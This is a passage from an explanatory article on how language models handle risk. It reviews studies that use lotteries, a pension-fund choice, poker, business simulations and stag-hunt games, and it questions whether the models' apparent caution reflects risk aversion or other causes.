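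Of 42 usable comparisons with the first round, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when the tokens bought computing power and by 1.06 when they controlled steering. Kimi K3's fell by 0.29 and 0.73, respectively. Steering had the larger effect in every comparison where the two clearly differed, perhaps because it changes the system itself and not just its resources. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices again didn't change.

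Some of this caution may come from how the models value computing power rather than from a dislike of risk. The researchers told the models that extra computing power would help the recipient with future tasks, but not how much of it each token provided. A model might assume that the first few processors help more than the last few, in which case a sure 9 tokens could be worth more than an even chance of 20.

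The money condition, which is closer to business use, had a mixed effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by 0.67 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.35 and Sonnet 5 by 0.25. Kimi K3 became less cautious by 0.39 tokens. Opus 5 hardly changed, perhaps because it was already so careful with a person's tokens.

These effects added up in Gemini. Choosing for a person lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.39 tokens, and attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. It would accept about 84 dollars in place of a person's even chance of 200 dollars or nothing. On the number-only baseline, where the dollars belonged to nobody, it was as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure.

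### A pension fund for teachers

For some models, the setting affected choices more than the beneficiary or the consequence did. In one story, the model manages a pension fund for public school teachers and must choose between two investments for the next decade. One grows at a fixed annual rate. The other has an even chance of growing by 12 per cent a year or by 2 per cent a year. The fixed rate differed between runs and was 5.5 per cent in one version.

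The safe fund, at 5.5 per cent, turns 100 million dollars into 171 million over ten years. The risky fund turns it into either 311 million or 122 million, for an average of 216 million, so choosing the safe fund gives up 45 million on average. Under the CRRA formula, only someone with an r above about 2.3 should choose the safe fund, and such a person would choose the safer lottery in the first nine rows of Holt and Laury's list.

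GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 were all strongly risk-averse in this story. Each would give up the risky fund, which returned 7 per cent on average, for a sure return of 5.6 per cent or less. This comparison understates their caution because high returns compound. A manager who cared only about the average amount of money after ten years would need a sure 8 per cent to give up the risky fund.

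For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, no other story had a reliable effect. One of these was about a disease treatment that gives half the patients 15 more years of life and the other half only 2, so serious stakes can't explain these models' caution. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that it comes from the large amount of specific advice about prudent investing in the models' training data.

In one reply, Opus 5 defends choosing the safe fund when it pays a fixed 6 per cent. It acknowledges that the risky fund has the higher average, but argues that the advantage is thin after compounding because the geometric mean of the two outcomes is equivalent to only 6.9 per cent a year. That is still more than 6 per cent, and Bernoulli's logarithmic rule ranks options by their geometric mean, so someone as cautious as that rule implies would take the risky fund.

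The argument that Opus 5 calls decisive is that a pension fund has fixed promises to keep, so it should maximise its chance of keeping them. That goal is sensible, but it supports the safe fund only if the promises require a return between 2 and 6 per cent a year. If they require 7 per cent, the safe fund is certain to fall short, while the risky one has an even chance of success. The story doesn't include the required return. In another reply, to a version with a fixed rate of 5 per cent, Opus 5 chooses the risky fund, calls the safe choice "a false form of prudence", and estimates that such funds typically assume 6.5 to 7 per cent.

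Another argument in Opus 5's response is that a shortfall hurts more than a surplus helps. This is plausible because teachers may lose benefits in a bad decade without gaining much in a good one. At a fixed rate of 6 per cent, the risky fund ends up 131 million dollars ahead of the safe one or 57 million behind, so a dollar of shortfall would have to matter about 2.3 times as much as a dollar of surplus to justify the safe choice. Some pension boards would surely accept that ratio. The pension fund also makes this bet only once, with its whole portfolio, so it can't rely on good and bad luck cancelling out as a company with many projects can.

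Caution is therefore defensible here, but Opus 5 had to supply most of the facts that justify it. It also made an arithmetic error in the reply that favours the risky fund, where it claims that the fund would be worth a sure 5.9 per cent a year even to someone with an r of 10. That is correct for a single year's return, but the same rate applies for all ten years, so the right figure is about 2.8 per cent, less than the 5 per cent on offer. A human adviser would do better to ask what return the fund needs, which would settle much of the disagreement between the two replies.

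### How much freedom an AI should have

In another story, the model is an AI system that may make some of its decisions without human review. It chooses between rules that fix how many and rules that give an even chance of 80 or 10 decisions in 100, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose a fixed 14 over the gamble, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and chose the gamble over a fixed 34. This story moved Opus 5 further from its number-only baseline than any other, by 0.44 on the scale from 0 to 1. Choosing for a person instead of itself in the token game moved it by less than 0.06.

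In the pension story, Opus 5 treats more money as better and focuses on how much a loss would hurt, but here it rejects the idea that more independence is better. It writes that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself, and that an AI system should earn more freedom through a good record, not "on a coin flip." It also treats possible errors in the riskier rules as a reason to distrust those rules altogether.

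If Opus 5 does not prefer more independence, its choice is weak evidence of how it handles risk. The researchers could check by offering it a choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 80. Choosing 14 would then reflect a view about oversight, since neither option carries risk.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

A model might become more cautious in a frightening story because it thinks the danger is greater, or because it acts more carefully at the same level of danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* separates these two possibilities. Six models from late 2025 and earlier, and 100 people, did three tasks:

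- steering a drone through a grid with walls and an unknown wind
- deciding how urgently a simulated patient needs care
- dividing money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility

In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted each decision into one of five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive. They estimated how each model's decisions changed with its danger rating, then averaged the estimated decisions over the whole range of ratings. Two models could therefore receive the same caution score even if one rated the danger high in every task.

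Most models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it made the same level of decision 99.7 per cent of the time. Grok 4 had the lowest figure, at 80.3 per cent. Qwen3-Max shows why it is useful to separate danger ratings from decisions, because its ratings for identical drone flights varied widely but it responded to any given rating in the same way.

Five of the six models also ranked in the same order in all three tasks: from most to least cautious, Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out one model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but if the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six would agree across all three tasks would still be below one in 2,000.

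The drone scoring may partly explain Grok 4's odd position. The researchers counted moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind, and moves right, towards the goal, as aggressive. But the wind pushed the drone left or right, so moving up or down could not correct for it. A model that moved up to get around a wall could look cautious for reasons unrelated to risk.

The models' order from most to least cautious could also stay the same while every model became much bolder in one task. The order doesn't always hold for newer models. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5 when deciding about 10 million dollars, but much less cautious in most of the stories. If one model is more careful than another with patients, a buyer has some reason to expect the same with investments, but still needs to test the models on the specific decision.

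The study also found that the models' scores fell within a narrower range than people's. This is weak evidence that models are unusually alike, because six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups varied equally. The same research group later asked human experts to read logs of models' decisions without knowing which model had made them, and the experts often misjudged how much risk a model was taking, according to the University of Florida's October 2026 article *AI with attitude?*. If that result holds more widely, a company can't rely on its staff to notice an overly cautious model just by reading its work.

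### Poker with rising forced bets

Researchers can use poker to measure both a model's usual style and how it adjusts when the risk changes. For *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which a player can bet any or all of her chips. In every hand, two of the six players must make bets called blinds. The others see their two private cards, then fold, match the current bet or raise it. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before any shared cards appeared.

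The researchers first seated six copies of the same model together for 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 was the boldest, entering about 45 per cent of hands and raising in about 21 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only about 18 to 23 per cent. The researchers then increased the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, with each of these three increases.

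| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

A model's baseline style is clearly separate from how it adjusts to rising blinds. Gemini and DeepSeek began with similarly cautious styles, but DeepSeek became more cautious as the blinds rose, while Gemini barely changed. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands and cut back mainly on raises, which fell by about 11 points over the three steps, roughly half their starting level.

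Playing fewer hands is less clearly the safe choice. A player who folds everything pays an average of 15 chips in blinds every six hands at the lowest level and 300 at the highest, nearly a third of her starting chips. Folding weak cards is also good poker, so entering few hands may reflect skill more than caution. When the six models played one another, GPT-5.4 won 31 per cent of hands and Gemini 8 per cent, but Rong and colleagues don't report how many chips each lost in the other hands, so it is unclear whether the bolder style was profitable.

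The researchers also gave one player only 500 or 100 chips and left the others with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini again hardly changed. Gemini's consistency would be a strength if its usual style suited every stack and blind size, but it could equally mean that the model ignores how many chips it has left, and a business adviser must never ignore how much cash a client has left.

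## Company simulations and strategy advice

Company simulations are closer to real strategy than bets or poker are, because a model runs a firm through many periods and its early decisions limit its later ones. But nobody tells the model the odds, so pessimism, short-sightedness or bad planning can easily look like risk aversion.

Researchers often describe a firm's choice of where to invest as a balance between exploitation, which means putting resources into the existing business, and exploration, which means putting them into new and uncertain ones. The organisation theorist James March made these terms popular in 1991. A strong preference for exploitation may be a sign of caution, but it may also reflect pessimism about the new business. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million either on its main product, for a certain return of $12 million, or on a new technology that will return $100 million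 if it works. If the technology has a 20 per cent chance of success, it is worth $20 million on average, and a risk-neutral firm should fund it. If the chance is 10 per cent, it is worth only $10 million, and the same firm should choose its main product. An observer who sees a firm choose its main product can't tell whether it is risk-averse without knowing what chance of success it assumed.

A model can also seem cautious because it is short of ideas. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a limited number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. The models could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test a promising one. Some re-tested too much and others too little. Those that re-tested too much were running out of new candidates worth trying. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and two of them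 made much better final choices on real protein data. The list did not make any candidate less risky, so risk aversion was probably not the main reason they re-tested so much.

### A battery maker with two technologies

The main evidence that leading models invest too little in growth comes from Allen and McDonald's *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026). They had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue and a newer technology, the supercapacitor, about 20 per cent. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget between the two technologies, with five possible lines of research for each.

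Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery, and no player can fully prevent the loss. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research in the right areas before customers want them, but sales can then grow very fast. Players who ignore supercapacitors can still make good profits but usually end up with a weaker company than at the start, while those who switch too early run out of money. The best results usually come from modest early research on supercapacitors while the old business stays efficient enough to pay for it.

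The research budget is small, at no more than 3 per cent of the player's forecast revenue. The MBA students in Allen and McDonald's comparison group averaged $1,335 million in revenue over the game. Three per cent of that is about $40 million, or $5 million a year.

A higher sales forecast allows more spending on research but also raises the risk that the player will be fired, which ends the game. The player is fired if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20 per cent short for more than three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row. A player who forecasts $200 million can spend $6 million on research, but she would be fired if she then sold only $90 million at the planned prices. With a forecast of $100 million, she would keep her job with the same sales but have only $3 million for research. Cautious forecasting can therefore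 leave the new technology underfunded even if the player isn't opposed to it.

Allen and McDonald replaced the names in the game with invented ones so that models could not recall published advice on how to win. This seems to have worked. Four of six models could describe the game and how to win it under its real name, but none could under the invented one.

The researchers measured total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. They scaled each measure from 0 (worst run) to 1 (best run) and averaged the three into a composite score. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

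OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average, as did GPT-4o. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below it. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but earned very little from supercapacitors. GPT-5 attributed one decision to pause all research on the new technology to "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements." Allen and McDonald conclude that the leading models are "rigid and risk averse."

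### Why GPT-5 neglected the new technology

The models' choices between bets do not fit that conclusion well. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the older models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, yet in the battery game it invested in the new technology while keeping the old one profitable. GPT-5.1, which is closely related to GPT-5, follows expected value closely when the odds are stated. If risk aversion decided the outcome, one would expect GPT-4o to have stayed with the old battery and GPT-5 to have funded the new one.

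The results do not divide neatly by age either, although Allen and McDonald describe a decline among the newest models. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they tested are both dated 16 April 2025, but finished on opposite sides of the students' average. Claude Sonnet 4, which beat the students, is a month newer than o3. Up to mid-2025, results differed at least as much between lighter and heavier models as between older and newer ones.

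Short-sightedness, rather than risk aversion, could explain these choices, because the risky technology in the game is also the slow one. GPT-5's stated reasons for stopping included the long wait.

The models may also have misinterpreted the goal. In the standard prompt, Allen and McDonald asked only for "the requested strategic decisions" and did not mention profit or growth, so a model could reasonably have aimed for profit. To test this, they told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still scored lower than lighter models had with the standard prompt, so misreading the goal explains at most part of their weakness.

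The same instruction led o3-mini and similar models to spend so much on supercapacitors that the company lost money and their games ended early. With the growth goal stated, newer models generally scored higher than older ones, although the average score was lower. The apparent decline across generations therefore appears only when the goal is left open.

The ranking also depends on the weights in the composite score. Suppose a profit-seeking model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on total revenue and 0.1 on supercapacitor revenue, while a balanced model scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the balanced model wins by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counted for 70 per cent and the other two for 15 per cent each, the profit-seeking model would win by 0.69 to 0.60. Total revenue and supercapacitor revenue were correlated at 0.76 across the models, so two thirds of the score mostly reflects growth.

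Profit alone would also be a poor measure, because the company still exists after the eighth year. If neglecting supercapacitors added $40 million to total profit but left the firm with $100 million less in yearly supercapacitor sales, investing would have been better for anyone who values a dollar of those yearly sales at more than 40 cents. Buyers of fast-growing companies often pay much more than that. So GPT-5 probably did leave its company worse off, though the size of the failure depends on the weights.

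The case for investing looks stronger in hindsight than it would to a first-time player, who doesn't know that the game is deterministic and that the right research always produces a breakthrough. Many promising technologies fail in real markets, so a model that expects this one to fail may be making a sensible guess. The students had a better reason for optimism because they played during a course on innovation that covered disruption, exploration and exploitation. Their total profit averaged $62 million but varied widely, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million.

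Allen and McDonald explain that o3-mini, the winner, often did well because its conservative prices made it less likely to lose the job. It spent very little on supercapacitors, yet in many runs it finished with about $50 million of revenue from them. Revenue from the new technology is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a model invested in it.

In an easier mode where players cannot lose the job, o3-mini dropped in the ranking and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, came first. GPT-5.2 may have played cautiously in the standard mode to protect its position, or forecasting errors may have ended its games. GPT-5 and o3 still earned high profits and little supercapacitor revenue in the easier mode, so the risk of losing the job does not explain their choices.

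There is fairly good evidence that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underinvested, but only weak evidence that risk aversion was the cause. Researchers could learn more about the cause by asking each model every year how likely it thinks a breakthrough is and how much it would be worth. If a model estimated a 50 per cent chance of a $100 million breakthrough within a year and still refused to spend $20 million, pessimism and impatience would not explain the refusal well. If it estimated a 5 per cent chance, refusing would be the risk-neutral choice.

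The project's public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models." But the newest models in the published study date from late 2025, and GPT-5.2's first place in the easier mode suggests that the weakness may not last. It is not yet known how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 would divide the research budget.

### A chief executive with four advisers

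A model might also recognise that a company needs to change and still make too small a change. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested for this with a benchmark called CEO-Bench. The model acts as chief executive of a company with three to five business units and decides what share of the company's resources to move between them. It must weigh conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom has information the others lack.

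Fixed rules score each plan, without a human or AI judge. One of the scores, "conditional boldness," depends mainly on how close the share of resources moved is to the share the researchers consider right for the company's situation. A healthy company with a clear opportunity should move a lot, while one short of cash should move less, so a plan can lose points for moving too much or too little.

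Boldness was the weakest of the four scores for all five models, at 58 to 70 out of 100. The models scored 79 to 93 for producing plans that obeyed the rules. The most common failure was moving too little, in 21 of the 65 plans. Thirteen plans sent money to the wrong units, ten were inconsistent with earlier decisions and five broke a hard rule. Dai and colleagues call the pattern a conservative default under ambiguity and suggest it may be common to all models trained to follow instructions.

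These counts exclude plans that moved too much, which also occurred. Two cases the researchers describe in detail show both errors. In one, a company has heavy debts and about eight months of cash left, but the market for one of its units is growing. In the other, a company has been building up a growth unit whose market then shrinks by 35 per cent, while an older unit has stabilised.

| Model | Share moved when cash was short | Score | Share moved when the growth market shrank | Score |
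|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron 9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

When cash was short, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief, moved the most and received the lowest score. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved about half as much as the two best models but still scored higher than Claude.

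The benchmark's measure of boldness is willingness to change the current allocation, not willingness to take risks. In the shrinking-market case, the highest-scoring plans took money away from the growth unit, which many investors would call a retreat to safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued to favour the growth unit for its long-term potential, but its plan counted as conservative because it moved only 3 per cent. A low score could therefore reflect attachment to existing plans as easily as aversion to risk.

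The standard for boldness is also open to question. Dai and colleagues base it partly on research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created more value than those that moved less. But successful companies may have moved more money because they had more good places to invest it. The benchmark includes no human players, so it can't show whether experienced executives would meet the standard.

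Dai and colleagues also report that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. The published averages don't support this. Models that are better at combining the advisers' views tend to have higher boldness scores, with a correlation of about 0.86, though five models are too few for this to mean much.

The evidence has other weaknesses. All five models are small or old by late-2026 standards, the 13 scenarios cover only seven invented companies, and each model answered each scenario once. At most, the results show that some weaker models tend to leave a budget roughly unchanged.

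### A finance chief who stopped checking the cash

Keeping things as they are can be dangerous in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. Han, Qian and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts a model in charge of the finances of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash. The game covers 132 months of good and bad economic periods. Each month the model can gather information and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or pass. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so a model that waits for a crisis before raising it is usually too late.

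If cash falls below zero, the game ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the last year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each use of an information tool. Han and colleagues tested 11 models and two senior finance professionals.

| Player | Runs survived | Average score | Months in which it passed | Average money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | $152.2 million | 2.3% | $207.1 million |
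| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8 million | 58.4% | $92.4 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2 million | 82.4% | $73.0 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million | 82.9% | $61.9 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0 million | 69.5% | $31.3 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 99.1% | $1.7 million |

Only 16 per cent of the models' runs lasted the full 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The professionals had built up a large reserve by then, but most models had not.

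GPT-5.4 took almost no action, which may look like extreme caution. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it began well, using nine tools in the first month and recognising that new loans were draining the company's cash. A forecast based on the tool's default assumptions then showed cash rising, and the model stopped treating the loans as a problem. It decided to preserve cash, reasoning that raising more would only add debt or dilute the shareholders. By month 27 cash had fallen about $6 million from its peak, but GPT-5.4 did not check the balance and relied on an outdated figure.

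This is poor planning more than risk aversion. GPT-5.4 wrote in cautious terms but took a risk that neither professional took. A finance chief who feared bankruptcy would have raised money early and watched the balance closely. Selling shares would have barely lowered the score, because the scoring formula charges no interest on equity and deducts nothing for dilution. Checking the balance every month of the game would have cost $660,000, less than 1 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's average score.

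Qwen3.5-397B failed differently. It ran many forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until its cash was nearly gone. It scored $16.0 million on average, about a fifth of what the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored.

The two professionals also differed in their attitudes to risk. The published averages and standard deviations imply that one raised about $110 million, all from selling shares, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it in loans. Both survived, scoring roughly $131 million and $173 million. Two people are too few to represent human finance chiefs, but their results show that players can succeed with very different amounts of debt.

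The instructions made staying solvent the model's primary objective, although the score also rewards growth. A model that survived with a small business might have been following its instructions. That explanation doesn't apply to most runs, which ended in insolvency.

### Start-ups that spend and start-ups that save

A different benchmark, also called *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), tests newer models. It gives each of 16 models $1 million to run a simulated software start-up for 500 days and scores each by its cash at the end. Customers' preferences are hidden and change over time, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. Each model ran the simulation three times.

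| Model | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in its best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to being too cautious. In its notes, it repeatedly recommended spending less, waiting and protecting cash, but it still lost more than 90 per cent of its money in its best run. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many approaches early on and became passive once it had a comfortable reserve. Claude Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the game.

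A model that sometimes goes bankrupt can still be a better choice for investors than one that never does. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost almost two thirds of the starting money. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, both around day 190, but still averaged $3.8 million if those runs count as zero, nearly four times what it started with. An investor with shares in many such companies would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, but a founder with her life savings in one of them might not. However, three runs are far too few for a reliable average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average comes entirely from one successful run.

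A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules did better than every model, finishing with $15.8 million. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, an advantage the models did not have. Its result shows how much more money the models could have made, but they could have fallen short through bad analysis as well as caution. Weaker models made much larger errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead, and they often advertised through the wrong channels.

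Restraint was also profitable in another simulation. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies, each run by a different player, into one market for 500 simulated days. Each started with $500,000 in cash. GPT-6 Astra, which repeatedly cut its stock and unused capacity, gained the most, averaging $117,000. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $98,000 after spending heavily on marketing and capacity and then shrinking the business as demand weakened. Most of the other models lost money on average, and Claude Sonnet 5, which is close to risk-neutral in most tests with bets, lost $314,000.

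About two thirds of the companies in the main runs finished worth less than they started, so being reluctant to invest would often have been wise in this market. Both successful models kept their spending in line with demand, one by staying lean and the other by expanding and then cutting back. Low spending is evidence of a low-risk bias only if spending more would have paid off on average, which researchers have to establish separately for each simulation.

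### Advice without a budget

Models that only give advice show a different pattern. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and other models to choose between opposing strategies in seven common business dilemmas. Across very different companies, the models mostly preferred standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term over short-term strategies.

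Levina (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this held across thousands of simulations. She compares the models to junior consultants who repeat what is popular. The researchers call such advice "trendslop." Fortune (2026) also describes answers that match management buzzwords better than they match the situation.

The preference for the long term is almost the opposite of what GPT-5 did in the battery game, where it stopped research because the results would take too long. Both findings can be right. A model that is only asked whether a company should favour the long term doesn't have to spend any money, and most business writing supports answering yes. In the battery game, every dollar spent on supercapacitors is unavailable to the old business, and the model receives this year's profit figure before the spending brings any benefit.

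Splitting a decision into yearly steps can also stop a model that favours the long term from investing. Suppose a technology costs $3 million a year for four years and then returns $30 million. As a single decision, this is $12 million for $30 million, which such a model should accept. In the first year, though, investing means spending $3 million with no return yet, and waiting a year seems harmless. If the model reasons this way every year, it never invests, even though it would approve the whole plan if asked.

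Choosing the fashionable strategy does not show that a model prefers risk either. Using AI to help workers may be safer than using it to replace them, and standing out from competitors may be safe for one company and reckless for another. The advice study does show that the models paid too little attention to the particular company. Their advice could therefore be too cautious for a firm with spare cash and too risky for one close to bankruptcy.

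The studies used different tasks and different sets of models, which may explain some of the contrast. A direct test would ask one model for a strategy based on the description of the battery company, then have the same model run the company for eight simulated years. The test would show a gap between advice and action if the model recommended early investment in supercapacitors and then spent nothing on them. A company choosing an adviser could run a similar test by asking the model to divide next year's actual budget line by line instead of asking whether innovation is important.

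## Decisions whose outcome depends on another player

When an outcome depends on another player, the odds are a belief about what that player will do, whereas in a plain bet they come from a coin or a draw. A company that turns down a joint venture may dislike risk, or it may expect its partner to back out, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone.

### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, at the same time and without talking. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. In one version, each hunter gets 9 points if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 1, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 8 whatever the other does.

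Suppose a hunter believes that her partner will choose the stag with probability p. Choosing the stag then earns her an average of 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p points, which is more than the hare's 8 only if p is above 7/8. If she is 80 per cent sure that her partner will choose the stag, her average is 7.4 points, so she should take the hare even if she is risk-neutral.

The game has two stable equilibria, one where both hunters hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. In either, neither hunter can do better by changing her choice alone. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) traces their usual names, payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, to work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1988. Hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant because it pays both hunters more. Hunting hares is risk-dominant because it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt either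 animal. On average, she would get 8 points from hunting hares and 5 from hunting the stag. Later theory suggests that players who keep making occasional mistakes may end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Risk aversion matters little in this version. A risk-neutral hunter needs to be 87.5 per cent sure of her partner to go for the stag, compared with about 91 per cent under square-root utility and about 95 per cent under Bernoulli's logarithm. With any of these attitudes to risk, she will take the hare if she is 80 per cent sure and go for the stag if she is 97 per cent sure. Her choice is therefore much better evidence of her trust in her partner than of her attitude to risk.

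*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) scores a model with a "Risk Index", the number of times it chose hare minus the number of times it chose stag, divided by 15 decisions, and treats high scores as risk-averse. But in the game above, a risk-neutral model that was 80 per cent sure its partner would cooperate would get the highest possible score, because hare would still have the higher expected payoff. Researchers could separate risk aversion from doubt about the partner by asking the model how likely its partner is to cooperate, then offering it the same payoffs as an ordinary bet with that chance of winning. If it took the bet but refused to rely on the partner, risk aversion would not explain the refusal.

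### Taking a risk on someone else's behalf

The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson used the stag hunt in 2009 to study how responsibility affects risk-taking. Their 96 participants played some rounds for themselves and some for a pair in which only one member decided. Participants chose the stag about 61 per cent of the time when playing for themselves but only about 44 per cent when playing for a pair.

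DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using the payoffs above. Two copies of the model played each other for 15 rounds and saw the results of earlier rounds. In the pair condition, the prompt described a teammate who would also be affected. The researchers ran 500 sessions of each condition, then tried several variations.

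| Player | Chose the stag for itself | Chose the stag for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 61% | about 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 76% |
| … with the options renamed A and B | 1% | 3% |
| … told that it is a man | 79% | 56% |
| … told that it is a woman | 63% | 18% |
| … told that it is competitive | 18% | 89% |
| … with a partner who picks the stag half the time | 36% | 38% |
| … with a partner who picks the stag 7/8 of the time | 74% | 88% |

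GPT-4o-mini took more risks when choosing for a pair, while people took fewer. The copies of the model usually settled on the same choice early and stayed with it, so the 500 sessions are closer to 500 independent observations than to the 15,000 decisions that the researchers' tests treat as independent. Even with only about 500 observations, the gap between 61 and 76 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

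The gap may, however, reflect what the model expects of the other player rather than its attitude to risk. A model told that the other side is also deciding for two people might expect that side to cooperate more, and would then be right to choose the stag more often. DeAngelo and colleagues did not ask the model what it expected. In bets without a second player, where such expectations don't apply, the models that changed most when choosing for a person became more cautious.

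The variations make the results harder to generalize. Renaming the options almost eliminated the risky choice even though the payoffs stayed the same, which no fixed attitude to risk can explain. The model may associate the word "stag" with stories about cooperation. Most of the personas also reversed the main result. When the researchers told the model that it was a man, a woman, 75 years old, an introvert or an extrovert, it took fewer risks for a pair than for itself, as people do.

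The games against the two random partners come closest to separating GPT-4o-mini's attitude to risk from its beliefs about what its partner will do. When the partner picks the stag half the time, the hare is worth 3 points more on average, but GPT-4o-mini still chose the stag in more than a third of rounds. When the partner picks the stag 7/8 of the time, the two options are worth the same on average, so a risk-averse player who knew the odds would always choose the hare, but GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the stag. It had to infer the odds from a few earlier rounds and may have misjudged them, but these results don't suggest that it avoids risk.

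How much a player should trust its partner depends on who the partner is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In games where a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had just cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano did so 2 per cent of the time. If both models behaved the same way in the stag hunt, a risk-neutral player should hunt the stag with Opus 4.6 and the hare with GPT-5 Nano.

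Affonso also reports that 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. Two of the four games behind the index are versions of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and crash unless one swerves. Swerving is the best response to a driver who seems likely to go straight, so a low score may mean that the model expected the other driver to go straight, rather than that it is cautious in general. The other two games are mainly about sending and interpreting messages.

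### When a bold partner meets a cautious one

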